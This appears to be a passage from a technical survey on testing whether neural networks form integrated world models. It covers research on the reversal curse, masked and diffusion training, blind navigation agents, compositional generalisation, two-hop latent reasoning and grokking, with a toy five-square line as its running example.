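A failed test shows that a network's behaviour doesn't fit the real environment, but the behaviour may still fit a different one. Suppose a system tracks the token perfectly but treats the line as having six squares. It allows R on square 5 however the token got there. Its compression score is 1.00, because it always treats two routes to the same square alike, but it fails to distinguish some squares correctly near the right-hand end. This system has an integrated representation of the wrong line. By contrast, no single line would account for the answers of the system that misplaced the token only after R R R L.

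Wolfram and Schein, in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, apply this idea to GPT-4o, an older language model. If its answers come from one faulty model of the world, it should make the same mistakes however a question is asked. They found that its mistakes were consistent across different wordings and languages, but often not across substantially different prompts that relied on the same information. So GPT-4o was responding to more than the surface of a question, but its knowledge did not behave like a single representation used for many questions.

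In chess, the kind of illegal move a network makes gives some indication of what went wrong. If it tries to move a piece from an empty square, or moves one of its opponent's pieces, its model of the board is wrong. Other errors, such as moving a piece that has to stay where it is to block a check, could come from a wrong model of the board or a poor grasp of the rules. Balogh and Jelasity found that these ambiguous errors were among the most common. A tester could narrow down the cause by reaching the same position through a different order of moves. If the network makes the same illegal move, the fault probably lies in how it handles that position. If the error disappears, the network is not treating the two routes as leading to the same state.

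## Testing whether knowledge can be used in reverse

Reaching one state by two routes is one test for an integrated representation. Another is asking the system to reverse a move it has learned. If a system represents the five-square line and has learned that R takes the token from square 2 to square 3, it should be able to say how to get from square 3 back to square 2. A memorised sequence doesn't help with this, because the system can only continue it in its original order.

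Reversal tests come in two forms, and a system can pass one and fail the other. In a recall test, the system learns a relation in one direction and is tested on it in the other. For example, a model learns that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, and the tester asks who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. In a retracing test, the system must undo an action or find its way back in an environment. Recall tests usually examine knowledge that training has stored in the weights, while retracing tests usually examine a state that the system is tracking from the input in its context.

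### When a reversal test is fair

Suppose a table is indexed by starting square and move, and its only entry is "from 2, R leads to 3". The table can't be used to find the way back from square 3, because it has no entry for that square. The position tracker subtracts one for every L, so it correctly predicts that L leads from 3 to 2 without having seen that move.

The comparison is fair because L always undoes R on this line. Under the changed rules described earlier, L on square 1 is legal but leaves the token in place, so a token that is on square 1 after an L may have come from square 1 or square 2. Even a perfect record of the current square isn't enough to tell which, so a wrong answer would not count against the system.

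Othello has the same problem. A player who places a disc turns over any opposing discs that lie in a straight line between it and another of the player's own discs. The turned discs then look like all the others of that colour, so you can't tell from the board which ones the last move flipped. A tester who supplies the whole list of moves can fairly ask for the previous board, because the list determines it. But a system could answer without undoing the last move, by replaying the game and stopping one move early.

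Tests of stated relations also need a check that the reverse question has a single right answer. "Anna lives in Paris" fails this check because millions of people live there. The best-known recall test passes because each of its descriptions fits only one person, as *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) points out.

### The reversal curse

That test comes from Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*. They invented celebrities and fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about them, meaning they trained the finished model further on these new examples. Thirty facts were always stated with the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and another 30 with the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne". Each of these 60 facts appeared in 30 different wordings. A further 30 facts appeared in both orders,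 so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible.

When the question followed the order of training, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right description 50.0% of the time and the right name 96.7% of the time. Names are easier to match exactly than descriptions. When the question reversed the order, the model scored 0.0% on descriptions and 0.1% on names. Picking one of the 30 names at random would have scored about 3%.

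A model might have learned the reverse direction too weakly for it to show in its answers. To check this, Berglund and colleagues also compared the probability that models assigned to the correct name with the probability they assigned to a random name from the same data. They found no detectable difference in models of four sizes. Larger training sets and other fine-tuning settings didn't fix the failure, which the researchers called the reversal curse.

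They also looked for it in facts that GPT-4 had learned in its ordinary training. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded on only 33% of these pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. The reverse questions covered only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the forward direction, so the gap between the two directions is larger than the difference between 79% and 33%.

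The celebrity result is weaker evidence in another way, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training data contained. The data probably included many more sentences that name the celebrity before the parent than the other way around. GPT-4 may also have learned to avoid questions about private individuals. But Berglund and colleagues found the same asymmetry in Llama models that had not been trained to avoid such questions, so avoidance probably does not explain all of it.

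### Why learning B from A need not teach A from B

A model trained on next-token prediction reads "A is B" from left to right. It adjusts its weights to make B more probable after A, and at no point does it have to produce A from B. In principle, the probabilities are connected by Bayes' rule:

P(A | B) = P(B | A) · P(A) / P(B)

But a network that computes P(B | A) well does not automatically compute the left-hand side. To get it from the rule, the network would have to compare many possible values of A, and next-token training doesn't require that.

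A very small network for the five-square line shows the asymmetry. Its weights form a grid, with a column for each square it can receive and a row for each square it can output. Training on "from 2, R leads to 3" raises the weight in column 2, row 3. The return move from 3 to 2 depends on the weight in column 3, row 2, which that example does not raise. Zhu and colleagues proved in 2024 that the same asymmetry arises in a simplified one-layer language model, as summarised in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026). As training continues, the probability of the forward answer approaches one, while the probability of the reverse answer never rises above chance.

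Large models have many layers, but research on how they recall facts supports the same conclusion. Their feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, seem to work like a store of keys and values. *DiffER* (2026) describes this memory as unidirectional because a value cannot be used to retrieve its key. Berglund and colleagues suggest that a training update on "A is B" may add information about B to the representation of A. Adding information about A to the representation of B would also make sense, but the update is "myopic" and does not depend on what a later question might require.

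This explains why a single example doesn't teach its own reverse, but not why models fail to learn a general rule. Ordinary text often states a fact in both orders, so a model that learned the pattern would make "B is A" more probable whenever it was trained on "A is B". Training GPT-3 on thirty facts in both orders did not lead it to do this for the other facts. The models therefore lack the necessary inductive bias, a tendency to learn the general rule rather than separate associations when the data fit both.

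### Reversing a fact in context

The same GPT-3 models could almost always reverse a fact when it was in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave the models three worked examples, then stated the fact in one order and immediately asked for it in the other. Accuracy was 100%, except that the smallest model scored 96.67% in one direction.

The difference comes from where the information is. When a fact is in the prompt, the activations contain both the name and the description. The model can use attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier parts of its input, to match the description in the question to the one in the prompt and copy the name beside it, whether the name or the description came first. When a fact is in the weights, the model needs a cue to retrieve it, and next-token training teaches it to use only the cue that came first in the training text.

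This test is easy, however, because a model can pass it by copying a nearby name when the right sentence comes immediately before the question. *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning* (Lampinen et al., 2025) makes a fuller comparison, giving models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. The models generally used the information more flexibly when it was in the prompt, although fine-tuned models could manage some reversals that formed part of a larger structure of knowledge. Fine-tuned models improved when the training data also included inferences that a model had drawn from the facts in context.

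In a second paper from 2025, Lampinen and colleagues call the underlying problem a failure of latent learning. The term comes from experiments in which rats explored a maze without any reward and later used what they had learned to reach food. During training, a model learns what helps with its present prediction and tends to miss what would help only with a different task later. They propose adding an episodic memory, which returns a relevant past experience to the model's context, where the model can use it in either direction.

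### Names and concepts

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, asked whether the failure to reverse facts comes from next-token networks themselves or from how they represent entities. They trained standard networks on invented facts with six pairs of inverse relations. For one group of entities, the training data stated facts in both directions, so the networks could learn how the relations in each pair correspond. For another group, the networks saw each fact in one direction and had to supply the other.

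When Wang and Sun represented each entity as a single learnable vector, their networks learned to reverse facts, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. This measure averages 1 divided by the position of the right answer in the model's ranking, so it is 1 if the right answer always comes first. When they instead gave each entity a two-word name and trained networks to predict the words, accuracy was 0.0%, regardless of the network's depth.

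Wang and Sun explain the difference as a binding problem, a term from cognitive science for the difficulty of combining information from different parts of a network into one concept. A language model's lower layers turn the words of a name into a representation of the person, and its upper layers prepare the name it is about to output. They conjecture that the model's representation of a person as the subject of a sentence doesn't match its representation of the same person as the answer, so the two directions of a fact have nothing in common.

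Their other conjecture is that names entangle people who should be separate. Let a and b be the representations of two people, and let α and β be the hidden activations that their names produce in the layer below. When a training step involves both people, the change to a is approximately

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α · β) ∂L/∂b

where L is the error and η the size of the step. The first term moves a in the direction that reduces the error. The second mixes in the change meant for b, and it is larger the more the names' activations overlap.

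To test the conjectures, they trained a network to predict the representation of the next concept instead of the words of its name. The network could then reverse many of the facts, but it did worse when it was deeper or when more people shared a first or last name. Giving each name its own slot in a special memory layer improved the results considerably. The memory layer did not help an ordinary next-token network, which suggests that the mismatch between subject and answer is the main obstacle.

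The experiments show that a network can learn reversal as a rule, at least in a small artificial world. They don't yet offer a practical remedy, because Wang and Sun had to give the network the positions of the concepts in the text, and the memory layer relies on every name belonging to exactly one entity.

### How recent models do

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To establish which facts a model had stored, they first gave it the original passage, cut off just before the answer. They then asked about the stored facts in both directions, without the passage.

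GPT-5 answered 82.9% of the direct questions and 74% of the reverse ones. Twelve of the 13 models did worse in reverse. The gap is much smaller than in Berglund's experiment, but here other documents in a model's training data may state a Wikipedia fact in the opposite order, so GPT-5 could have learned many of the reverse answers directly. This score therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 can reverse a fact that its training data states in only one order. Recall also depends more on how well known a fact is than on the direction of the question. Gemini 3 Pro recalled 84.6% of stored facts from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited.

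The gap disappeared in multiple-choice questions, where reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about as hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models associate the two ends of a fact in both directions and only have trouble recalling the answer. But a multiple-choice question supplies the candidates, so a model could answer it using the fact only in the forward direction. Asked which of four bands played its first show at the Boardwalk club, a model could recall where each band first played and pick the one that matches.

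The same doubt applies to the effect of "thinking", the text that a model generates before its final answer. With thinking, GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. Calderon and colleagues believe that thinking helps a model find the stored fact. It could also let the model write down candidates and check each one in the forward direction. Either way, thinking removes much of the reversal curse in practice for well-documented facts. The result without thinking is a better test of how the model stores a fact.

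### Masked training and the two-entry explanation

Some remedies change what the model has to predict. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. Masked training blanks out words anywhere in a text and has the model fill them in from the words on both sides. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on reversed name-and-description facts, while Llama scored 0%.

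Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined what such training changes inside a model. They wrote a forward fact as "A > B" and its reverse as "B < A", and called A the source and B the target. Many facts appeared in both directions during training. The test facts appeared only as "A > B", and the model then had to complete "B <".

The experiments compared ordinary next-token prediction with two masked methods. In masked language modelling, the network receives the whole sentence except for the blanks. In the other method, a next-token model receives a copy of the sentence with blanks, then learns to produce the complete sentence. The "simple" data are artificial three-token facts about 1,000 entities, the "nonsense" data are comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the celebrity data come from Berglund and colleagues.

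| Training | Simple | Nonsense | Celebrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |
| Masked language modelling | 100% | 60.2% | 86.4% |
| Next-token prediction after a masked copy | 99.5% | 16.7% | 45.0% |
| Masked training in which the source is never blank | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row identifies what makes masked training work. If the model had to fill in B and the relation but never A, it could not answer a single reverse question, even though it saw A and B together just as often. (The middle two rows don't compare the methods fairly on the nonsense and celebrity data, because one used BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, and the other a Gemma model with 4 billion.)

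In a further experiment, Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a masked network that always saw B but never had to predict it. The network couldn't complete "A >" with B, even though its training data presented them in that order. Using a word as a clue does not teach the network to produce it as an answer, so the failure is not specific to reversal.

The masked models had learned more than that A and B go together. They produced A only when the wording made it correct, and they never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp", which would have reversed the relation.

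To test whether the two directions shared a representation, Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded activations at the point where the model supplies the missing name. They measured the angle between the activations for each fact and its reverse, then averaged it over 20 facts. The average angle was large, and in the masked language model it was about as large as the angle between unrelated facts.

Distance alone can't rule out that a model applies one fixed transformation to turn any fact into its reverse. The researchers therefore subtracted the activations for each reverse from those for its forward fact, and trained a linear probe to tell these differences from the differences between two separate facts. With masked copies, the probe could not distinguish reversals from differences between unrelated facts. With masked language modelling, it mainly confused reversals with differences between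 facts about the same source. Both results are consistent with a model that has stored two entries, one for each direction.

The probe could only have found a linear transformation, and Coda-Forno and colleagues say a systematic nonlinear one remains possible. They also measured activations just as the model was about to give different answers, B in one direction and A in the other. Those activations would differ somewhat even if both answers came from a single stored fact. They reply that a shared representation should still make the activations for the two directions closer to each other than those for unrelated facts. That is reasonable, but activations from before the model has settled on an answer would be better evidence.

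### What masked diffusion models share

A masked diffusion model generates text by filling in blanks over several rounds, in any order. The reversal curse affects these models less than it affects next-token models. The usual explanation is that they learn to use context on both sides of a blank. Jeon and colleagues point out that this explanation is incomplete. Training on "A is B" with A blanked out teaches the model to recover A when B comes after the blank, but in the reverse question, "B is" followed by a blank, B comes before the blank.

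They fill the gap for a one-layer model. There, the contribution of B to the score for A is

α · Y(A, B)

where Y(A, B) is the stored evidence that B gives for A, and α is how much attention the blank pays to B. In designs that encode only the relative positions of words, position affects α but not Y. Filling in the blank before B increases Y(A, B), and the same stored number then serves when the blank comes after B, as long as the model still attends to B.

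Experimental results support this explanation. A one-layer diffusion model trained on only one order scored between 34% and 56% on the reverse order, depending on sequence length, while a next-token model scored 0%. Changing the position encoding also had the predicted effect. For ten-token sequences, reverse accuracy was 11.5% with an encoding that makes the stored evidence depend on position, 43.1% with the rotary encoding common in current language models, and 99.8% with one that shifts attention only by a fixed amount for each distance.

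The model does transfer the fact to a word order it has not seen, but it doesn't hold the fact in a single representation. Y(A, B) and Y(B, A) are separate numbers, like the two cells in the grid for the five-square line. Masked training sets both because it sometimes blanks out A and sometimes B. The analysis fits the two-entry explanation and adds that each entry works in more than one position. It doesn't cover how a model learns which relations are inverses, or what stops it from wrongly reversing a relation, such as concluding that a child is its parent's parent.

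### Filling in the missing direction

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, kept next-token training unchanged but added statements with no new information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", to the training data. They prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, this is enough for a one-layer network to reverse facts.

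The argument depends on an inductive bias. Among all the weight grids that fit the data, training tends towards the one with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure that is low when a few simple patterns account for the whole grid. Suppose that Alice's husband is Bob, and simplify by requiring a weight of 1 wherever the training data demand an association:

| Output | Input: Alice | Input: Bob |
|---|---|---|
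| Alice | 1 | x |
| Bob | 1 | 1 |

The 1 at the bottom left is the forward fact, the other two 1s are the identity statements, and x is the reverse direction, which the data don't cover. For x up to 1, the nuclear norm is √((1 − x)² + 4), which is smallest at x = 1, so the simplest grid includes the reverse association. Without the identity statements, the simplest grid has a 1 for the forward fact and 0 everywhere else, so it lacks the reverse association, as in the reversal curse.

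Real language was harder. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 invented couples, sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help at all. A roundabout version, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", did work when combined with "The name of Alice's husband is Bob" and "The name of Bob is Bob". The model can then learn to treat "Alice's husband" and "Bob" alike, and so give Alice as Bob's wife. Reverse accuracy reached about 50%, compared with nearly zero when the model was trained on the forward facts alone.

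The remedy is fragile. Accuracy was close to 100% when the names were single-token numbers, but about 10% when they were three tokens long. The model also tended to take a shortcut by repeating the name in the question, answering that the wife of Bob is Bob. The successful version resembles a two-step question, because the model has to connect two statements about the same man. It also makes Alice an answer during training, which is consistent with Coda-Forno's finding that the source must be a prediction target, but here the model never had to produce Alice from the name Bob.

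### Return journeys by blind agents

Retracing a route is a better test of a world model in the sense of a tracked state. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots that could sense only their own movement to reach a given point in a building. The robots' networks had a general-purpose memory and no built-in map. Even so, the robots reached the target about 95% of the time in new buildings, often by following walls, and they used information from about 1,000 past steps.

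To find out what the memory contained, the researchers took its contents at the end of a journey and gave them to a second agent. They trained this agent either to repeat the journey or to go back from the target to the starting point. The second agent took more efficient routes in both directions than agents that began with an empty memory or with the memory of an untrained network. Efficiency is the right measure because a blind agent can usually reach a target even in a building it has no memory of.

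The second agent also took shortcuts. If the first agent had felt its way along several walls and into a dead end, the second could skip that part of the route. A recording of the outward journey, played backwards with each turn inverted, would have led it through the same detours. The memory must therefore have contained something about the layout of the building, which makes it more than what Tolman called a strip map. It was still an incomplete map, because it retained little about detours that the first agent had explored and abandoned.

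The second agent had its own training, so part of the skill of reading the memory came from that training. The comparison with empty and untrained memories shows that the useful information came from the first agent's journey, but not that the first agent could have used it to return by itself. A stricter test would change the first agent's goal on arrival and check whether it can find its own way back.

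### Designing a reversal test

The tester should use invented facts or a new environment, because the reverse of a real fact may have been in the training data. The training data should include other facts in both directions, so that the system can learn which relations are inverses. A failure in reverse counts only if the system succeeds in the forward direction. It also helps to ask for the same kind of answer in both directions, because a name is easier to match than a long description. Even when the system doesn't give the right answer, it is useful to check whether that answer has become more probable.

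Another control uses a prompt that states the relation in the wrong direction, such as "glon are more dangerous than". A system that answers "femp" has learned only that the two words are associated.

When a system fails a fair recall test, the tester can conclude that training did not make that fact available in reverse, but not that the system cannot track a state in context. GPT-3 scored about 0% when it had to reverse facts stored in its weights and nearly 100% when the facts were in its prompt. A network that plays a board game computes the position from the moves in its input, so a failure to reverse stored facts is very little evidence about whether it tracks the board.

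A pass is also ambiguous. On the five-square line, a table with the unconnected entries "from 2, R leads to 3" and "from 3, L leads to 2" answers both questions correctly. A tester can distinguish such a table from an integrated representation by changing the environment after training. Suppose a new square, X, is added between squares 2 and 3, and the system learns only that R from 2 leads to X. A system with one representation of the line should also answer that L from X leads to 2, while the table has no entry for moves from X. Researchers have tried something similar with language models by editing a single fact in the weights. According to Berglund and colleagues, one such editing method did not work in both directions, which suggests that the model had stored the two directions separately.

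## Testing whether known parts can be combined in new ways

A system that stores its facts as separate entries may also fail when a question requires combining two of them. Suppose a language model has learned that Oakland is in California and that California's capital is Sacramento. It should be able to name the capital of the state that contains Oakland, even if it was never trained on that question. Correctly handling new combinations of separately learned parts is called compositional generalisation.

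### Holding out combinations

The tester lists the parts, teaches each one alone and checks that the system has learned them. A system that doesn't know California's capital will fail the question about Oakland, but that failure doesn't show whether it can combine facts. The tester then keeps some combinations out of the training data and tests the system on them. Training usually includes other combinations, so that the system can learn what kind of answer such questions require.

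The answer also has to be hard to reach in any other way. If Oakland and Sacramento often appear in the same texts, a model could link them without going through California. Finally, the tester has to decide whether the system may write down intermediate steps. A model that writes "California" before it answers then only has to answer a simple question about California.

On the five-square line, the difficulty of the test depends heavily on which combinations the tester holds out. Suppose a system learns only two trips, from square 1 to square 3 and from square 3 to square 5, each as a list of squares. The trip from 1 to 5 is new, but a system that can only replay whole trips will get it right by joining the two end to end. The trip from 2 to 4 is shorter but harder, because the system has to start partway through the first stored trip and stop partway through the second.

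This test would not work if the system had learned the trips as moves. Both trips would then be R R, as would the trip from 2 to 4, so a system that always answers R R would pass.

Even with lists of squares, the system doesn't need a map to get from 2 to 4. It could store a table of single steps (after 1 comes 2, after 2 comes 3, and so on) and write one square at a time until it reaches its destination. Counting the moves from 2 to 5 without writing down the squares between them is harder, because the system would have to look up three steps in a row internally if it relied on the table.

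### SCAN

Lake and Baroni introduced SCAN, the best-known test of this kind, in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). A network receives a command in simplified English, such as "jump around right", and must produce the matching sequence of actions. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) recounts that the networks were almost perfect when the commands were randomly split between training and test, but did very poorly when the test required longer action sequences than the training data or used a word they had learned only in isolation. For example, a network might learn "jump" only by itself and other verbs both alone and with "twice", then fail on "jump twice".

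The networks had not learned to represent a new verb similarly to the verbs they knew, so what they had learned about "run" did not carry over. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) avoided that problem by testing new combinations of familiar words. Performance improved, but the researchers still concluded that the networks had not learned the rules for combining words. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) objected that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalisation.

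These networks were recurrent. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, have largely replaced that design, so the recurrent networks' scores matter less now than the difference between the splits. When a tester divides commands at random, almost every test command closely resembles commands in the training data, so a network can score nearly 100% without having learned how the parts combine.

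### Two facts in one question

Questions like the one about Oakland have become a standard test for language models. The question doesn't name California, but the model needs this "bridge" to get from the city to the capital. If the model has to answer without written steps, it must find and use the bridge internally. In 2023, Press and colleagues measured how often models that knew both facts still failed to combine them, and called this rate the compositionality gap.

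Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for signs that models use the bridge at all. One of their prompts was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder. They checked whether the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" strengthened the model's internal recall of Stevie Wonder more than a description of somebody else did, and then whether strengthening that recall made the model rely more on its stored information about his mother.

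For some types of relation, there was evidence of the whole route in more than 80% of prompts. On average, though, the evidence that models found the bridge was much stronger than the evidence that they used it. Larger models were better at finding it but no better at using it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites later studies with the same pattern, in which a model retrieves the right bridge but its higher layers often fail to use it.

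A correct answer doesn't prove that a model used the bridge either. Suppose a model is asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. It could answer "the United States" because her name and that country often appear together in its training data, or because that is a common answer to questions about countries. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) found that 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset were open to such shortcuts.

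The SOCRATES dataset includes only questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents, which the researchers used as a substitute for training data they couldn't inspect. They also removed questions that a model could answer from part of the wording. They tested 41 models without letting them write out intermediate steps, and counted only questions where the model had answered correctly about each fact on its own. The best models answered about 80% of these questions correctly when the bridge linking the two facts was a country, but only 5% to 6% when it was a year.

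An average over the whole dataset would hide this difference, since 6,975 of its 7,232 questions have a year as the bridge and only 166 have a country. The 80% therefore comes from few questions, nearly all about national anthems and country codes, but the gap is far too large to be due to sampling error. Yang and colleagues also found the bridge in the models' activations more often for the types of question that the models answered well, which suggests that the models used the bridge to reach many of those answers.

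### Facts from separate documents

Filtering makes shortcuts unlikely, but it can't rule them out while the training data remain secret. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by using invented facts. Each of their 693 sets of facts linked a person to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth, as in "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 sets, the training data also included the combined question, which asks where Russ's spouse was born. For the other 243, the models learned the two facts separately, and the combined question appeared only in the test.

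The researchers fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. All four learned the individual facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance. To check for partial learning, the researchers also compared how well two of the models predicted the right city with how well they predicted cities taken from other questions. They found almost no difference at any point in training.

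Balesni and colleagues then tried to fix the failure. A transformer's layers run in a fixed order, so a model can't use Hay to look up the city if it stores her birthplace in an earlier layer than her marriage. Facts stored in random layers would be in the right order about half the time, so if order were the only obstacle, the models should have answered about half the questions. The researchers trained the marriages into the lower layers and the birthplaces into the layers above, but the model still couldn't combine the facts. They also trained a model to represent the spouse in a middle layer. It learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

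Models could combine facts under other conditions:

| Where the two facts came from | Accuracy without written steps |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt | Above chance |
| One invented, one real and already known | About 20% |

The last row is the best evidence that a language model can combine facts it has never seen together. For example, Llama 3 8B learned that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, then had to name the creator of that person's favourite language. No training text could have contained the answer. The model knew about 65% of the real facts, so it would have scored about 65% if it had combined facts perfectly. It scored a little under a third of that.

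Balesni and colleagues suspect that the internal representation a model uses to produce the word "Hay" is unsuitable for looking up facts about Hay. Wang and Sun proposed a similar mismatch to explain the reversal curse. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) also traces the failure to fine-tuning, which stores a fact as an answer to give, while the later step of a combined question needs an entity to look up. When the researchers stored new facts in the form that the model reads, it combined them more often than facts it had already learned. If this result holds up, the failure comes largely from the training method rather than from a general limit on what transformers can combine. It is less clear why a single real fact was enough to make combination possible in the earlier experiment.

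Models can fail to combine facts even when the facts are in the prompt. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that language models tended to guess at random when the prompt also contained distracting premises. A small transformer trained on the task also guessed at random for a long time, then suddenly reached 100% accuracy.

The language models in SOCRATES and in the experiments with invented facts date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. Balesni and colleagues saw signs that the gap between answers with and without written steps was narrower in larger models. But that comparison used real facts, so larger models may simply have memorised more of the combined answers.

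### Training long past memorisation

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) examined whether a network can learn to combine facts internally if it trains for long enough. They created an artificial world of 2,000 entities, each the subject of 20 facts, and trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 facts. Most of these facts also appeared in the training data as parts of two-step facts, with about seven two-step facts for each single fact. The researchers kept 5% of the single facts out of the two-step facts, so the network learned them only individually.

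The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Up to then, it had correctly answered at most 9.2% of questions about new pairs of familiar facts. After about 50 times as many steps, it correctly answered almost all of them. Researchers call this late improvement grokking. But the network's accuracy on questions that combined the facts that had been set aside was still zero after two million steps.

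Storage needs plausibly explain the late improvement. A network that memorises every combination has to store about eight items for each familiar fact, namely the fact itself and roughly seven two-step facts. A network that combines facts internally needs at most two copies of each fact. In the long run, training tends to favour the solution that stores less, and its advantage grows with the number of combinations per fact. With 18 two-step facts for each single one, the network reached 96.7% on new pairs before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding more entities while keeping the same proportions made no such difference.

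To find out why the network failed on questions that used the set-aside facts, Wang and colleagues replaced activations at different points in the network and recorded when the answer changed. The lower layers looked up the bridge, and the upper layers used it to look up the answer. The network can't send the bridge back to the lower layers, so the upper layers need their own copy of any fact used in the later step. Training had created copies only of facts that appeared in that step. When a question used set-aside facts, the network still found the right bridge, but its upper layers had no copy of the fact needed to get the answer.

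The five-square equivalent would be a system that stores the step from 3 to 4 twice, once for trips that start on square 3 and once for trips that pass through it. With only the first copy, the system couldn't use the step on the way from 2 to 4. That is not an integrated representation, even though the system answers many new questions correctly.

A comparison task supports this explanation. The network learned facts such as people's ages, then had to determine which of two people was older. It can look up both ages at the same time in the same layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact. The network succeeded even with facts that had never been part of a comparison during training. In the original task, sharing weights between layers improved results on the set-aside facts, as expected if missing copies were the problem.

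*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that a transformer that shares weights between layers used the same reasoning path on familiar data before and after its late improvement. It concludes that the long extra training fits memorised facts into an existing structure. It also found that a network can improve late without using this structure, so late improvement alone is not evidence that a network combines facts internally.

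### Inferring values from scattered evidence

Wang and colleagues also tried a harder version of the comparison task. For some entities, the training data never gave a value such as an age, only comparisons with entities whose values it did give. The network then had to compare two of the entities with missing values. It was right 99.3% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. Its activations showed that it had inferred most of the missing values from the separate comparisons, and it could use them in new comparisons.

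Language models can do something similar with geography. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between known cities and five cities identified only by codes, such as "City 50337". The codes stood for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, but the training data did not include this information. One distance places a coded city somewhere on a circle around the known city, and several circles can narrow its location to a point.

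The known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from the coded city, so that a single short distance couldn't reveal the answer. The researchers also added random errors of up to 200 kilometres, so that the model couldn't just match a distance it had memorised. They used 25,225 examples, about 5,000 for each coded city.

Without writing any intermediate steps, the models named the right city 56% of the time. They were also asked which of five dishes people commonly eat there. The four wrong dishes came from nearby countries. The models gave the right dish an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for a random choice. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

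With up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead, GPT-3.5 did no better than the baseline. The opposite happened with reversed facts, where GPT-3 could reverse a fact given in its prompt but not one it had learned in training. This is probably because reversing a fact requires only one sentence, while locating a city requires combining many numbers, which training can do gradually.

The experiment shows that a model can combine scattered evidence into one representation and use it to answer different kinds of question. It is weaker evidence that the model can place a new point on a map. The researchers chose famous cities because the models were biased towards them. When the hidden city was Ankara, the models answered Istanbul, even if the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. They could tell London from Paris, which are about as far apart as Ankara and Istanbul.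 A model that had worked out coordinates should not have mistaken Ankara for Istanbul. The models may instead have matched each code to the best-known city that roughly fitted the distances.

In another task, Treutlein and colleagues trained models on the inputs and outputs of simple arithmetic functions. The models could often state the function and use it in reverse, but when they had to apply one learned function to the result of another, they beat the baseline by only 6%.

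### A geometry from memorised links

GPT-3.5 had already learned a lot of geography. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that start with no such knowledge and memorise arbitrary links between points. The main test uses a path-star graph, in which many separate arms of equal length spread out from a central point. The network receives the label of the point at the tip of an arm and must output the path to it from the centre.

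The first step is hard because the network has to choose the right arm out of thousands using only the label at the far end. After that, each point has only one neighbour further out, so the rest of the path is easy. When earlier researchers put a small new graph in each prompt, transformers trained to predict the next point learned to follow an arm outwards but guessed which arm to take.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues instead used one large, fixed graph. The network memorised it link by link and learned the complete paths for 75% of the arms, then had to find the paths for the rest. On graphs with up to 50,000 points and 10,000 arms, accuracy on the unseen arms was as high as 100%. The network could also learn the opening step when the training on paths covered only that step. With 10,000 arms, a random guess would be right once in 10,000 tries, or once in 2,500 if the network had learned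 to rule out all the training arms.

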